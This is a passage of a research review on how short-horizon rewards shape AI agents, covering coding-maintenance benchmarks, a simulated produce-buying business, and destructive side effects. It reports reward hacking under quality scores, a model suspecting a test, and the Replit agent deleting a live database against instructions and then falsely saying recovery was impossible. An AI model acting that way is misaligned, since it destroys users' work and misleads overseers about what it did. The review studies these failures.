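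Some of the individual gaps mean little. One benchmark had only 16 tasks comparable across all the models, so a single task shifts the result by six points, and the researchers ran each condition only once. The combined result is more convincing. In 454 cases the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and in 64.3% of these it succeeded from the human code, a split that chance would very rarely produce. However, the models may have seen the human code during training, which would give it an advantage unrelated to maintainability.

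The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found that standard measures of complexity do not predict which code will cause trouble. In CodeThread, the clearest warning sign in the code was a change in how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, an agent's version might quietly return an empty value where the human version would raise an error. With such a change, the odds that only the human code would lead to success were 1.8 times as high. So here too the trouble seems to come from what the code does, although the existing tests didn't cover the difference. These changes explain only part of the gap. An AI judge traced the failing test to such a change in about a fifth of the cases it examined, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

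The tasks also differ. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites the functions that the next task concerns, so any peculiarity in its version is likely to matter. In SWE-Maintain, 78 of the 200 later changes touched none of the files that the developers had altered earlier in the sequence, and the typical change was 17 lines long, so harmful differences in code that passes its tests would have less effect on the results. CodeThread is therefore better evidence that subtle damage exists, while SWE-Maintain is better evidence of how much it matters over a few small maintenance tasks.

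Neither provides much evidence about long projects. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which covers longer sequences of changes, compares agents that continue from their own work with agents that take on each step separately. At the start, the continuing agents needed slightly more turns because they had to explore an unfamiliar project. They then needed about 17% fewer because they already knew the code. Later in the sequence, rework and error recovery took up more of their effort. A sequence of two or three tasks may end before this extra work builds up.

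### What human maintainers would accept

In all these studies an agent did the later work, but people also have to read and change the code, and tangled code may be harder for them to work with than for an agent. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. Because the maintainers are responsible for these projects, in reviewing a change they are in effect predicting how much trouble it will cause later.

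The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted for how strict and variable such reviews are. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes. On average, the models scored about 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the automatic tests.

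The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, despite passing the tests. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some of the agents' failures were therefore immediate ones that the tests missed, while others would cause trouble only for people reading the code later. The overall acceptance rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now failed only on quality.

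The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were unable to do better, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The prompts in SlopCodeBench support this on style. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has since turned the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects and specified what they would merge.

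### Why these results do not identify a cause

SlopCodeBench, SWE-Maintain, CodeThread and METR's review all tested finished agents, and none varied the training reward. The agents behaved as one would expect after training on a short-horizon objective that rewards them only for passing the current tests. METR (2025) had suggested that such training would make models better at whatever a program can score automatically than at things like documentation. But other causes would produce the same behaviour. Models learn to code from human repositories, more than half of which also eroded over time. The prompts asked only for a solution to the present task. And an agent that cannot run the hidden tests may have no way to find out that it has broken a feature.

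Another experiment shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents on a repository whose instruction file was partly out of date. In 133 runs the agent followed a wrong path given in the file, and in 130 of them it then found the right location, usually by searching. The agents finished their tasks without correcting the file, although a one-line edit would have kept the next agent from making the same mistake. They almost never mentioned where the wrong path had come from. Because the agents had just discovered the problem, their failure to fix the file is a clear example of short-sighted behaviour. But the users had asked for a code fix, and an agent that edits files nobody mentioned can also do harm. The paper describes the result as what agents do by default, not what they would do if asked.

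Developers rarely publish their rewards in enough detail to compare with such results, but Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has published some. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor rewarded Composer 2 for correctness, succinct code and sound engineering, with additional rewards for coding style. Orlanski and colleagues tested both Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor built it from. Composer 2 met the core requirements at 52.6% of checkpoints and Kimi K2.5 at 39.8%, but both had an average erosion of 0.72, and their verbosity was almost the same, at 0.45 for Composer 2 and 0.44 for Kimi K2.5.

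Cursor also changed much else in the training, and the two models may have run in different software, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it shows no sign that rewarding good style within single tasks makes code hold up better over a sequence of tasks.

### Training for what comes later

Some researchers have changed the reward. Standard GRPO training gives every test-passing attempt at a task the same credit, however messy its code. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a second agent inspect all the attempts, run checks where necessary, and rank the ones that passed. It ranked them on their approach, their precision, whether they avoided unnecessary changes and side effects, and how well they fit the existing code. The training algorithm then moved credit from the worse passing attempts to the better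 ones.

In the earlier example, two of eight attempts passed and each received a credit of +0.75. If the better one keeps its full weight and the other gets half, the algorithm scales both up so that their total stays at 1.5, which gives credits of +1.00 and +0.50. Failed attempts keep their −0.25. When the researchers reduced the credit of weaker attempts without scaling the total back up, the model's attempts became much longer and its results became unstable.

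They compared this method with ordinary test-based training on a 310-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. After 28 training steps, the model trained with the ranking solved 62.2% of a set of long programming tasks, while the model trained the ordinary way solved 50.2%. A separate judge, Claude Opus 5, gave their code average ratings of 4.03 and 3.70 out of 5, respectively. So a reward for quality can improve code without making it less correct. However, the judge rated a sample of only 30 tasks, using the same five criteria that the training had rewarded. The comparison also came after the ordinary model had declined from solving 58.5% of the programming tasks at step 20. The researchers stopped its training at step 28 because its results were deteriorating rapidly. They did not test how well another agent could extend either model's code. The reward depends on the ranking agent's forecast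 of what will be easy to maintain, and the evidence from SWE-Maintain suggests that tidiness is a weak predictor of how easy code is to maintain.

An earlier experiment, *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), also compared training runs with and without a quality reward and reported better code with it. Quality scores are also easy to exploit. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes a method whose developers found that a model rewarded only for quality wrote empty programs or nothing but comments, which scored very well. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a model rewarded for low complexity can learn to split its code into artificially small functions. This would also exploit SlopCodeBench's erosion measure. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study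 that had trained a model on a learned maintainability score and then checked the result with independent measures.

If broken behaviour does most of the harm, penalising it is a more direct approach. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds training tasks from groups of related changes in real projects, where some changes depend on others. Its reward counts the new tests that pass and subtracts a penalty for each previously passing test that now fails. A change also can't earn more credit than the changes it depends on, so a new feature that passes all its tests earns only half credit if the component underneath passes half of its own. Li and colleagues report that this reward trained agents better than a simple pass-or-fail reward or a plain count of passed tests. However, the agent still submits all its work as a single patch, so it never has to return to its own code.

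Companies with many users can observe what happens to code after the agent finishes. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot model, which suggests code as a programmer types, to get as many suggestions accepted as possible. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour short, simple suggestions, so the company also began to optimise for how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. This resembles hindsight feedback, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion may delete it after noticing its faults. Reward hacking still occurred, as an early version of the model learned to write longer suggestions padded with comments. GitHub had to penalise unnecessary comments to correct this.

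Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions to its real edits and can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison with users, the updated model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues say that feedback usually arrives within an hour, which is long enough to show that an edit doesn't work but much too short to show that a design will make next month's feature harder to build. Because the reward could not penalize the model for code it had not written, the model also began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, until Cursor changed the reward.

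None of these methods rewards an agent for how well later work on its code goes. Researchers could test whether this would help by using task sequences like those in SWE-Maintain. They would train two copies of the same model, rewarding one only for passing the current task's tests and the other also for the success of later tasks that start from its code. The same independent agent would then continue from each copy's work. If the researchers ran all the regression tests in both cases, any remaining difference would come from the longer horizon, not from better checking.

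Such training would have the usual difficulties of a long horizon. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which discusses designing rewards for coding agents, lists credit assignment among the main unsolved problems.

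## A simulated produce buyer whose mistakes cost money weeks later

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, a simulation built at the company Oro AI. The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter, and its only score is the profit at the end, which includes the delayed effects of its decisions. An order that was too small in week two can still lower the score in week ten. The researchers tested 16 finished models. They also trained smaller models, first on single decisions and later on end-of-quarter profit.

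### The buyer's job

The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with regular orders. At 5 a.m. each day the agent searches the business records, reads suppliers' quotes and places orders, which take a day or more to arrive. It can also switch on *shortfall cover* for a customer, a standing instruction to go to the local market at 6 a.m. and buy whatever the customer's order is missing, for about two and a half times the wholesale price. Fixed rules then simulate the rest of the day.

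A new conversation starts every morning. The agent sees a summary of the business and its saved notes, which are limited to about 5,000 words, but remembers nothing else from earlier days.

The agent's decisions have three delayed effects. First, when a product runs out, the sales records omit what shoppers would have bought had it been in stock. If a product sells 9 kg and is out of stock for 8 of the day's 16 opening hours, the records show 9 kg, although shoppers would probably have bought about 18. An agent that treats recorded sales as demand will order too little again. Second, incomplete deliveries can drive customers away. In some versions of the simulation, a customer whose deliveries are 10% short for three weeks ends up ordering two-thirds less. Third, emergency purchases prevent this but use up cash that the agent needs for its next orders.

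Each of the six simulated businesses comes in three versions. In normal quarters, customers keep ordering whatever happens. In customer-loss quarters, they react to shortfalls, and in supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable for orders placed from Day 21. The three versions look identical to the agent on the first morning, so the normal quarter shows how the same model behaves when shortfalls have no lasting cost. The researchers considered 42 candidate tasks and kept only delayed effects that would cost an inattentive buyer a significant amount, so the benchmark doesn't show how common such effects are in real businesses.

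Unsold stock counts as an asset until it spoils or can no longer be sold in time, so the agent gains nothing by running down its stock to save cash. If shortfalls have reduced customers' orders by the end of the quarter, the score also includes a deduction for the orders forecast to be lost over the next 28 days. This deduction extends the horizon past the end of the episode, so the agent can't let customers down in the last week without lowering its score.

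### One shortfall and its later cost

Suppose a restaurant orders 100 kg of tomatoes a day at $3 a kilogram, and tomatoes cost $2 a kilogram wholesale (both prices are invented). One morning the agent orders too few, and the wholesaler has only 90 kg when the restaurant's delivery is due.

With shortfall cover, the wholesaler buys the missing 10 kg locally at $5.08 a kilogram. It pays $50.80 for tomatoes that it sells for $30, losing $20.80. Without cover, it delivers 90 kg and compensates the restaurant with 5% of the missing goods' value, or $1.50. Leaving cover off therefore saves $19.30 that day.

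If the same thing happens every day for three weeks, the total saving is about $405. But if the restaurant reacts to shortfalls, by then it will be ordering about 67 kg a day less. At a margin of $1 a kilogram, the wholesaler loses $67 a day, which cancels the saving in about six days. If the restaurant's orders are still that low when the quarter ends, the score falls by a further $1,680, because the simulation values the lost orders at 30% of their price. The best decision would have been to order another 10 kg wholesale in time, which would have cost $20 and brought in $30.

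Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, made a very similar calculation in one of its quarters. A customer had placed a normal order for onions after an incomplete delivery, and from this one order the model concluded that shortfalls did not affect later orders. In its written reasoning, it compared a penalty of 295 with an emergency premium of 3,305 and decided that cover should be off. It switched off cover 31 times on Days 73 and 74. Deliveries for the quarter fell short by 441 kg, the deduction for lost customers was $4,177, and the business lost $13,913. The model had considered the later consequence but wrongly put it at zero, which Merton would have called an error.

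A run of Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, shows how an agent could find out. The model switched on cover for two of the six customers on Day 2. On Day 10 it found that the other four customers' orders had fallen by 40 to 50%, while the covered customers were ordering as much as before. It covered the remaining four that morning.

### Most models earned less than a fixed rule

For comparison, Bansal and colleagues ran three programs without a language model. The simplest, the Fixed Buying Rule, estimates demand from the past 14 days, corrects for hours when the shelf was empty, and orders enough from the cheapest supplier to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. It makes emergency purchases only when they cost at most 5% more than the customer's price, keeps no notes, and never changes its method. It earned $6,412 a quarter on average. A scripted expert, which uses wholesalers'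 working practices and covers every customer from the first day, earned $10,795. The third program, which was given future events in advance, earned $16,923.

Each of the 16 models attempted the 18 tasks three times. Five of the 864 attempts ended in technical errors, leaving 859 scored runs. Only three models earned more than the fixed rule on average, and eight lost money. The table shows the average profit for those three models and some of the others.

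| Buyer | All quarters | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed Buying Rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

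Claude Opus 5.5 earned only $650 less than the fixed rule in normal quarters but almost $8,000 less in the others. It can evidently do the daily job, and most of its disadvantage comes from the delayed effects. GPT-6 Luna did badly even without those effects, so its losses are weaker evidence about its foresight.

The fixed rule involves no reasoning about customers, and it rarely pays for emergency cover. It does well largely because it keeps enough stock to avoid many shortfalls. A good result in SMB Bench therefore doesn't prove that a buyer thinks far ahead, since a sensible fixed rule can have much the same effect.

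### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Bansal and colleagues studied nine of the models more closely, using 485 runs. All nine bought 5% to 42% less produce than the fixed rule, and runs that bought less also earned less. This correlation alone doesn't show that small orders caused the losses, because a wholesaler that has lost customers or run out of cash will also buy less.

In 136 cases, an agent's notes included a numerical forecast of demand for a product. In 107 of these (79%), the agent stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned "a modest increase in its forecast". It kept ordering far less than suppliers offered, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

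The researchers also looked at weeks in which a product had been unavailable for at least a quarter of opening hours and the agent had written that it should stock more. GPT-6 Astra raised its orders in 3 of 26 such cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 5 of 24. The simulation can restart from any morning with the same later events, so the researchers replayed these episodes with the orders the agents had planned in their notes. Profit rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. This is causal evidence, at least within the simulator, that the planned orders were more profitable than the ones the agents placed.

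A similar gap appeared with customers who react to shortfalls. Customers could react in 323 quarters. In 69 of these, the agent wrote that customers were ordering less because of its own incomplete deliveries, but it then extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 of those 69. Grok 4.7 noted the connection in 26 quarters and never acted on it that quickly, while orders from unprotected customers fell by more than 80%. On Day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it did not switch on cover until Day 71.

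The 69 out of 323 understates what the agents foresaw, because an agent that covers every customer from the start never sees their orders fall and so has nothing to write down. By Day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5% of its customers' products and Gemini 4 Argon had covered all of them. Agents responded promptly in 12 of the 69 quarters, which is better evidence because in all 69 the agent had identified the problem and could still act on it.

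The models' behavior in normal quarters also suggests that they were not learning from lost customers. Of the 15 models for which the researchers have such records, none increased its cover reliably more when customers were reacting than when they were not. Between Day 14 and Day 88, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 increased the share of products it covered by 13.2 percentage points in customer-loss quarters, but by 25.6 points in normal quarters, where it had nothing to learn about lost customers.

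This behaviour only partly fits Merton's account, in which immediate interests shut out consideration of later consequences. In the 57 quarters where an agent recorded the connection but didn't act promptly, it had considered the later consequence. There is also little sign that these agents weighed the loss of customers and chose to accept it, as with de Zwart's permitted outcomes. They wrote down a correct diagnosis, but it had too little influence on what they bought. In the quarters where an agent neither recorded the connection nor took early protective action, it is unclear whether it lacked the knowledge or was too occupied with the day's orders to think about it.

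Sometimes the agent did have a reason for waiting. In both the normal and the customer-loss version of the same business, Grok 4.7 wrote that it had no evidence of shortfalls reducing future orders and would leave cover off until it saw some. This did no harm in the normal version. In the customer-loss version, orders from customers without cover fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual level, and on the last day Grok still described their sensitivity to shortfalls as unverified in its notes. It never ran the inexpensive comparison between covered and uncovered customers that Gemini 4 Argon made.

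### Rewarding one decision at a time

The results so far come from finished models whose training the researchers did not control. Bansal and colleagues also trained models themselves on four of the businesses, using a fifth to choose between versions and a sixth for a final test.

The first attempts rewarded one small skill, restocking onions after a shortage. The reward, a short-horizon objective, scored each morning's decision by its estimated local benefit compared with the fixed rule's decision. Training reliably raised the score on the business used for training, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gain in score did not carry over to other businesses.

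The score had left out several ways that one decision affects the rest of the business. Suppliers charge for dispatching small loads, so the cost of ordering onions depends on what else is on the truck. Stock bought today affects how much will be marked down or thrown away later in the week. All the orders draw on the same cash, which also pays for emergency purchases. The reward encouraged the agent to order large quantities of a single product, and some early prototypes had as many as 306 cases a quarter turned away because the storage rooms were full. Some of these costs arrived later and others fell on other products the same day, so the score left out both what Merton called "further" consequences and what he called "other" ones.

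This training produced a buyer that ordered too much, while the finished models in the benchmark ordered too little. Short-horizon training can lead to errors in either direction, depending on what the score leaves out. The finished models' small orders don't show that their developers trained them on short-term rewards. This early experiment is weaker evidence than the shopping experiment because the paper gives the direction of the changes but not their size.

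The researchers next trained a Qwen model to imitate 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs by leading models. It became better at predicting the recorded actions, but when it had to run the business from Day 60, it failed in 17 of 24 attempts, usually because it wrote a command in the wrong format. It never earned more than the run it was continuing. Imitation may have worked so badly because the records left out the leading models' private reasoning.

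### Rewarding the rest of the quarter

The method that worked better starts from situations that leading models had reached. The researchers restored the business from an archived run as it stood on one morning between Day 60 and Day 85. Qwen3.8-27B then played the remaining days four times, with the same suppliers' offers and random events each time. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it ended the quarter with more profit than the archived run, and 0 if it earned less or broke down.

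The credit for each continuation depends on how rare success was. If one of the four succeeds, it receives +3 and the others −1. If two succeed, they receive +1 each and the others −1. If all four have the same result, nothing changes. One group continued a Gemini 4 Argon run that had finished with a loss of $3,632. Two continuations ordered more in the first few days and lost $2,725 and $2,883. One that switched off cover lost $3,725, and one that ran out of cash lost $3,737. All four started with the same business, so the difference in profit reflected their decisions after Day 60. This makes *credit assignment* much easier, although every action in a continuation still receives the same credit.

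When the reward was the profit itself, a continuation that broke down counted as a loss of $65,000. This lowered the group's average so much that the other three continuations received a large positive credit even when they had done poorly. If each of them finished $45,000 above that floor, for example, each got a credit of +15. Over the first four rounds of training, the share of continuations that reached the end fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the simpler reward.

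The researchers trained the model for only four rounds of 16 continuations. They then compared it with the untrained version on the sixth business, over 12 quarters each.

| Result on the test business | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter that the agent switched cover off | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that began with every customer covered | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
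| Recognition of stockout effects in its reasoning | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

After training, the model detected hidden demand about as often as before, but it protected its customers much more consistently. This supports the view that detecting a problem and acting on it are separate abilities.

The gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could easily be zero. When quarters with the same conditions and random events are compared, about 60% of the total gain comes from a single quarter, in which the untrained model switched off cover 31 times. Both versions made almost no incomplete deliveries in the customer-loss quarters, so a reduction in them cannot explain the trained model's higher profit there. On the fifth business, the trained model's apparent advantage depended on one untrained run that broke down and received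 a $25,000 penalty. The untrained version won under the selection rule the researchers announced beforehand.

In the final test, the researchers told both models that the most successful buyers covered every customer on the first morning and seldom switched the cover off, which they had worked out from records of the four training businesses. Neither model discovered for itself that customers needed protection, so the drop from 5.8 to 1.0 mostly shows that the trained model followed good advice more steadily. The researchers also didn't train an otherwise identical model on a shorter horizon, so the comparison shows the effect of the training as a whole and can't isolate the effect of its longer horizon.

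Steady protection was also expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, against $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and made them on 72 of the 90 days. It could have bought about 90% of these goods from ordinary suppliers on credit. Bansal and colleagues suspect that another of their own instructions caused this. It told the model to stock no more of a product than it would sell before the shelf price was due to be reduced. For 12 of the 20 products, the reduction came after two days, although the products would keep for at least a week. The model held less than a day's stock on average, while deliveries took about a day and a third. The emergency purchases then drained its cash, and in 5 of the 12 quarters some purchases for customers failed because it had run out of money.

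On the fifth business, adding the instructions about cover and stock limits raised the untrained model's profit by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and lowered it by $9,346 in normal quarters. These figures come from very few runs, and the two instructions changed together, but the results suggest that protecting customers, like insurance, wastes money if the danger never arises. An agent that cannot yet tell which kind of quarter it is in may reasonably hesitate to protect customers.

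### Memory, planning or caution

An agent might ignore its own diagnosis for reasons other than being absorbed in an immediate result. It may forget the diagnosis, fail to turn a correct idea into a workable plan, or be reluctant to spend money.

Forgetting caused some of the losses. The software rejects any attempt to save more than 4,000 bytes of notes at once, with a message to split them up. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to rewrite its whole notebook in one go, and after a rejection it saved its notes the same day only 44% of the time, compared with at least 91% for the other models. In 15 of its 54 runs it went 40 days or more without saving a note, and those runs earned far less than its others. But forgetting doesn't easily explain the 107 cases in which an agent stocked far less than its own forecast, because the forecast was in notes that the software displayed every morning. *Vending-Bench*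 (Petersson, 2025), an earlier test in which models ran a simulated vending machine, also found no clear connection between when the models broke down and when their working memory filled up.

There is more evidence for poor planning as an explanation. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, changed during the simulation, and the models had to explain each weekly order in writing. They named between 84% and 88% of the problems, usually within a week. The researchers scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 matches a simple rule that ignores all the warning signs and 1 matches a program that draws statistically ideal conclusions from the same observations as the models. A score of 1 is a demanding standard because the program, unlike the models, also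 knows the true probabilities in the simulation. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23. The two models that did worse than the simple rule had named problems slightly faster than the other two.

The agents in STOCKTAKE noticed far more problems than those in SMB Bench, probably because the task made problems easier to notice. STOCKTAKE's instructions described the kinds of problem that could occur, and the agent's own decisions never caused them. In SMB Bench, an agent must work out that customers are leaving because of something it did.

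The STOCKTAKE agents also failed in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but stopped ordering by sea because it had 104 units on the way, even though they were stuck behind the same blockage. It had no stock for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure but ordered 80 more units when it needed about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. It went on paying for them long after the canal reopened. An agent preoccupied with the immediate emergency might behave like DeepSeek, but Sonnet's mistake looks more like bad arithmetic about a delay it knew of. Deb and Krishnan also warn against reading too much into shortages that follow a correct diagnosis. All four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they recognised a problem than in weeks when they missed one, because the worst problems are the easiest to notice.

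Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, provide some evidence that a long horizon isn't the only difficulty. Their agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. At the start of each week, the software clears the agent's past actions from its working memory, leaving only a file of notes. Only three of 16 models finished with more than $1 million, even in the best of three runs. Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million. A fixed set of rules made $15.8 million, though the researchers had searched for its best-performing settings. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash by then, every model they tried still lost money. These agents had trouble coordinating prices, advertising and product development even when nothing after day 50 counted.

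The small orders in SMB Bench fit well with caution about spending. Agents commonly buy too little across the nine models, sometimes even when their own forecasts call for more. A real cash shortage is a less likely explanation for the best models, which never ran out of money for emergency purchases in 27 quarters on the test business. However, a cautious agent is not necessarily short-sighted. It may be protecting today's cash, which would be close to Merton's idea, or trying to avoid having produce spoil next week, which is also a later consequence.

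SMB Bench can restart from any morning, so researchers could test these explanations separately. They could return to a day when the agent ordered less than it had forecast and display the forecast next to the order form. If the agent then ordered more, it had probably overlooked the forecast the first time. If it ordered more only after being told that unsold stock would not spoil or that cash was plentiful, caution would be the better explanation.

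Results from the current version of the vending-machine test suggest that several causes can operate in the same model. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent receives $500 and has a year to increase its bank balance, while some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead by mid-November with $16,484. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000.

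Claude Fable 5.2, one of the three models that beat the fixed rule in SMB Bench, came only twelfth in the vending-machine test, with $9,628. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, paid 40% more for the same goods and had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs thinks Fable's reluctance to take risks is only part of the explanation. Fable also recognised that it was in a test and recalled details of the published benchmark, so it suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained. Such suspicion gives an agent a reason to keep its orders small that it would not have in a real business.

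## Agents that damage a user's work while finishing a task

A coding agent can delete a folder of someone's unfinished work in a second and still complete its task. This harm is immediate, whereas the produce buyer's mistakes took weeks to show up in the accounts. Merton's definition also covers immediate harm, because it includes an act's "other" consequences.

Suppose two attempts at fixing a bug pass all the tests, but one also deletes the user's notes. If the reward depends only on the tests, training reinforces the deletion along with every useful step in that attempt. A longer episode would help only if a later task needed the notes. Rerunning the tests for earlier features wouldn't help, because those tests wouldn't check whether the notes still exist.

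A completion score can reward damage. If a user's half-finished edit makes the tests fail, undoing the edit may be the quickest way to pass them. Agents also get little experience of other people's work during training, because each attempt typically runs in a disposable copy of a project where only the agent changes files. An agent trained this way might well treat everything in its workspace as its own, though this explanation is untested.

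### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. On 18 July he wrote on X that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", meaning the live data, and called this unacceptable. The deletion is well established because the customer and the company agree on it.

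The evidence that the agent broke an instruction comes from Lemkin. SFist (2025) reports that he shared screenshots in which the agent admitted disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that none could be restored. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's later post that the agent was wrong and "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options.

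Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100. The claim of panic is the weakest evidence in the case, although it closely resembles Merton's account of strong feeling shutting out calculation. The agent wrote it afterwards, for a user who wanted an explanation, and its statement about recovery, which Lemkin could check, was false. A model trained on human writing can produce a plausible confession whether or not anything like panic occurred, so this one is no more reliable than the excuse of Merton's thrown rider.

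Merton's three questions therefore remain largely open. The public statements don't establish what result the agent was pursuing. If it knew the database was live, it could presumably have foreseen that deleting it would do harm. Masad's remedy was to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so the agent had evidently been able to reach both. If it mistook the live data for a test copy, it made what Merton called an error. It is unknown whether an urge to finish something kept the agent from considering the loss, and nothing in these statements connects the deletion to how the underlying model was trained. Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

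### Rewarding an agent for leaving the user's edits alone

OpenAI has published more about how its coding agent, Codex, is trained to avoid such damage. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, OpenAI warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy data. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, which stops it from changing files outside the current project. But the user's unfinished edits are usually inside the project, so the sandbox doesn't protect them.

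According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore added a second model to reinforcement learning to simulate the user. This model made conflicting edits during the task, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. The method adds something the agent can damage and counts the damage in the score, without changing the episode's length.

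OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores for the first four models in the table come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and the rest come from its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The two later cards add a harder test, in which an agent that has been working for a long time must undo its own changes and leave the user's intact. Higher scores are better.

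| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Harder test: user's work preserved | Harder test: perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the original test but almost always failed the harder one. It had apparently learned to leave a conflicting edit alone without learning to track who had made which changes. The score for preserving users' work rose sharply only with GPT-5.4 Thinking, after OpenAI also trained its agents on the harder test's situation, with simulated user work to protect. So rewarding an agent for avoiding one side effect may do little to prevent a closely related one, and developers can't list every file,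 account and machine that a user cares about.

The rise from 0.66 to 0.90 also can't be attributed to the reward alone, because successive models differed in many ways and OpenAI reports no pair that differed only in this training. Some of the improvement may have come from instructions. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions that Codex's instructions now also told the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later disclosed that OpenAI had used extra cautious prompting in its earlier evaluations. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to do without that prompting, and the largest of its three sizes, Sol, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same comparison. The test also plants conflicts on purpose, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that a model damages one in ten real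 projects.

By September 2026 the training covered more kinds of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arise. OpenAI then tested its models on office tasks in realistic software. The instructions were ambiguous and some resources looked alike, but there was always a safe way to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. Unintended outcomes of any kind, including unauthorised payments and leaked data, fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra.

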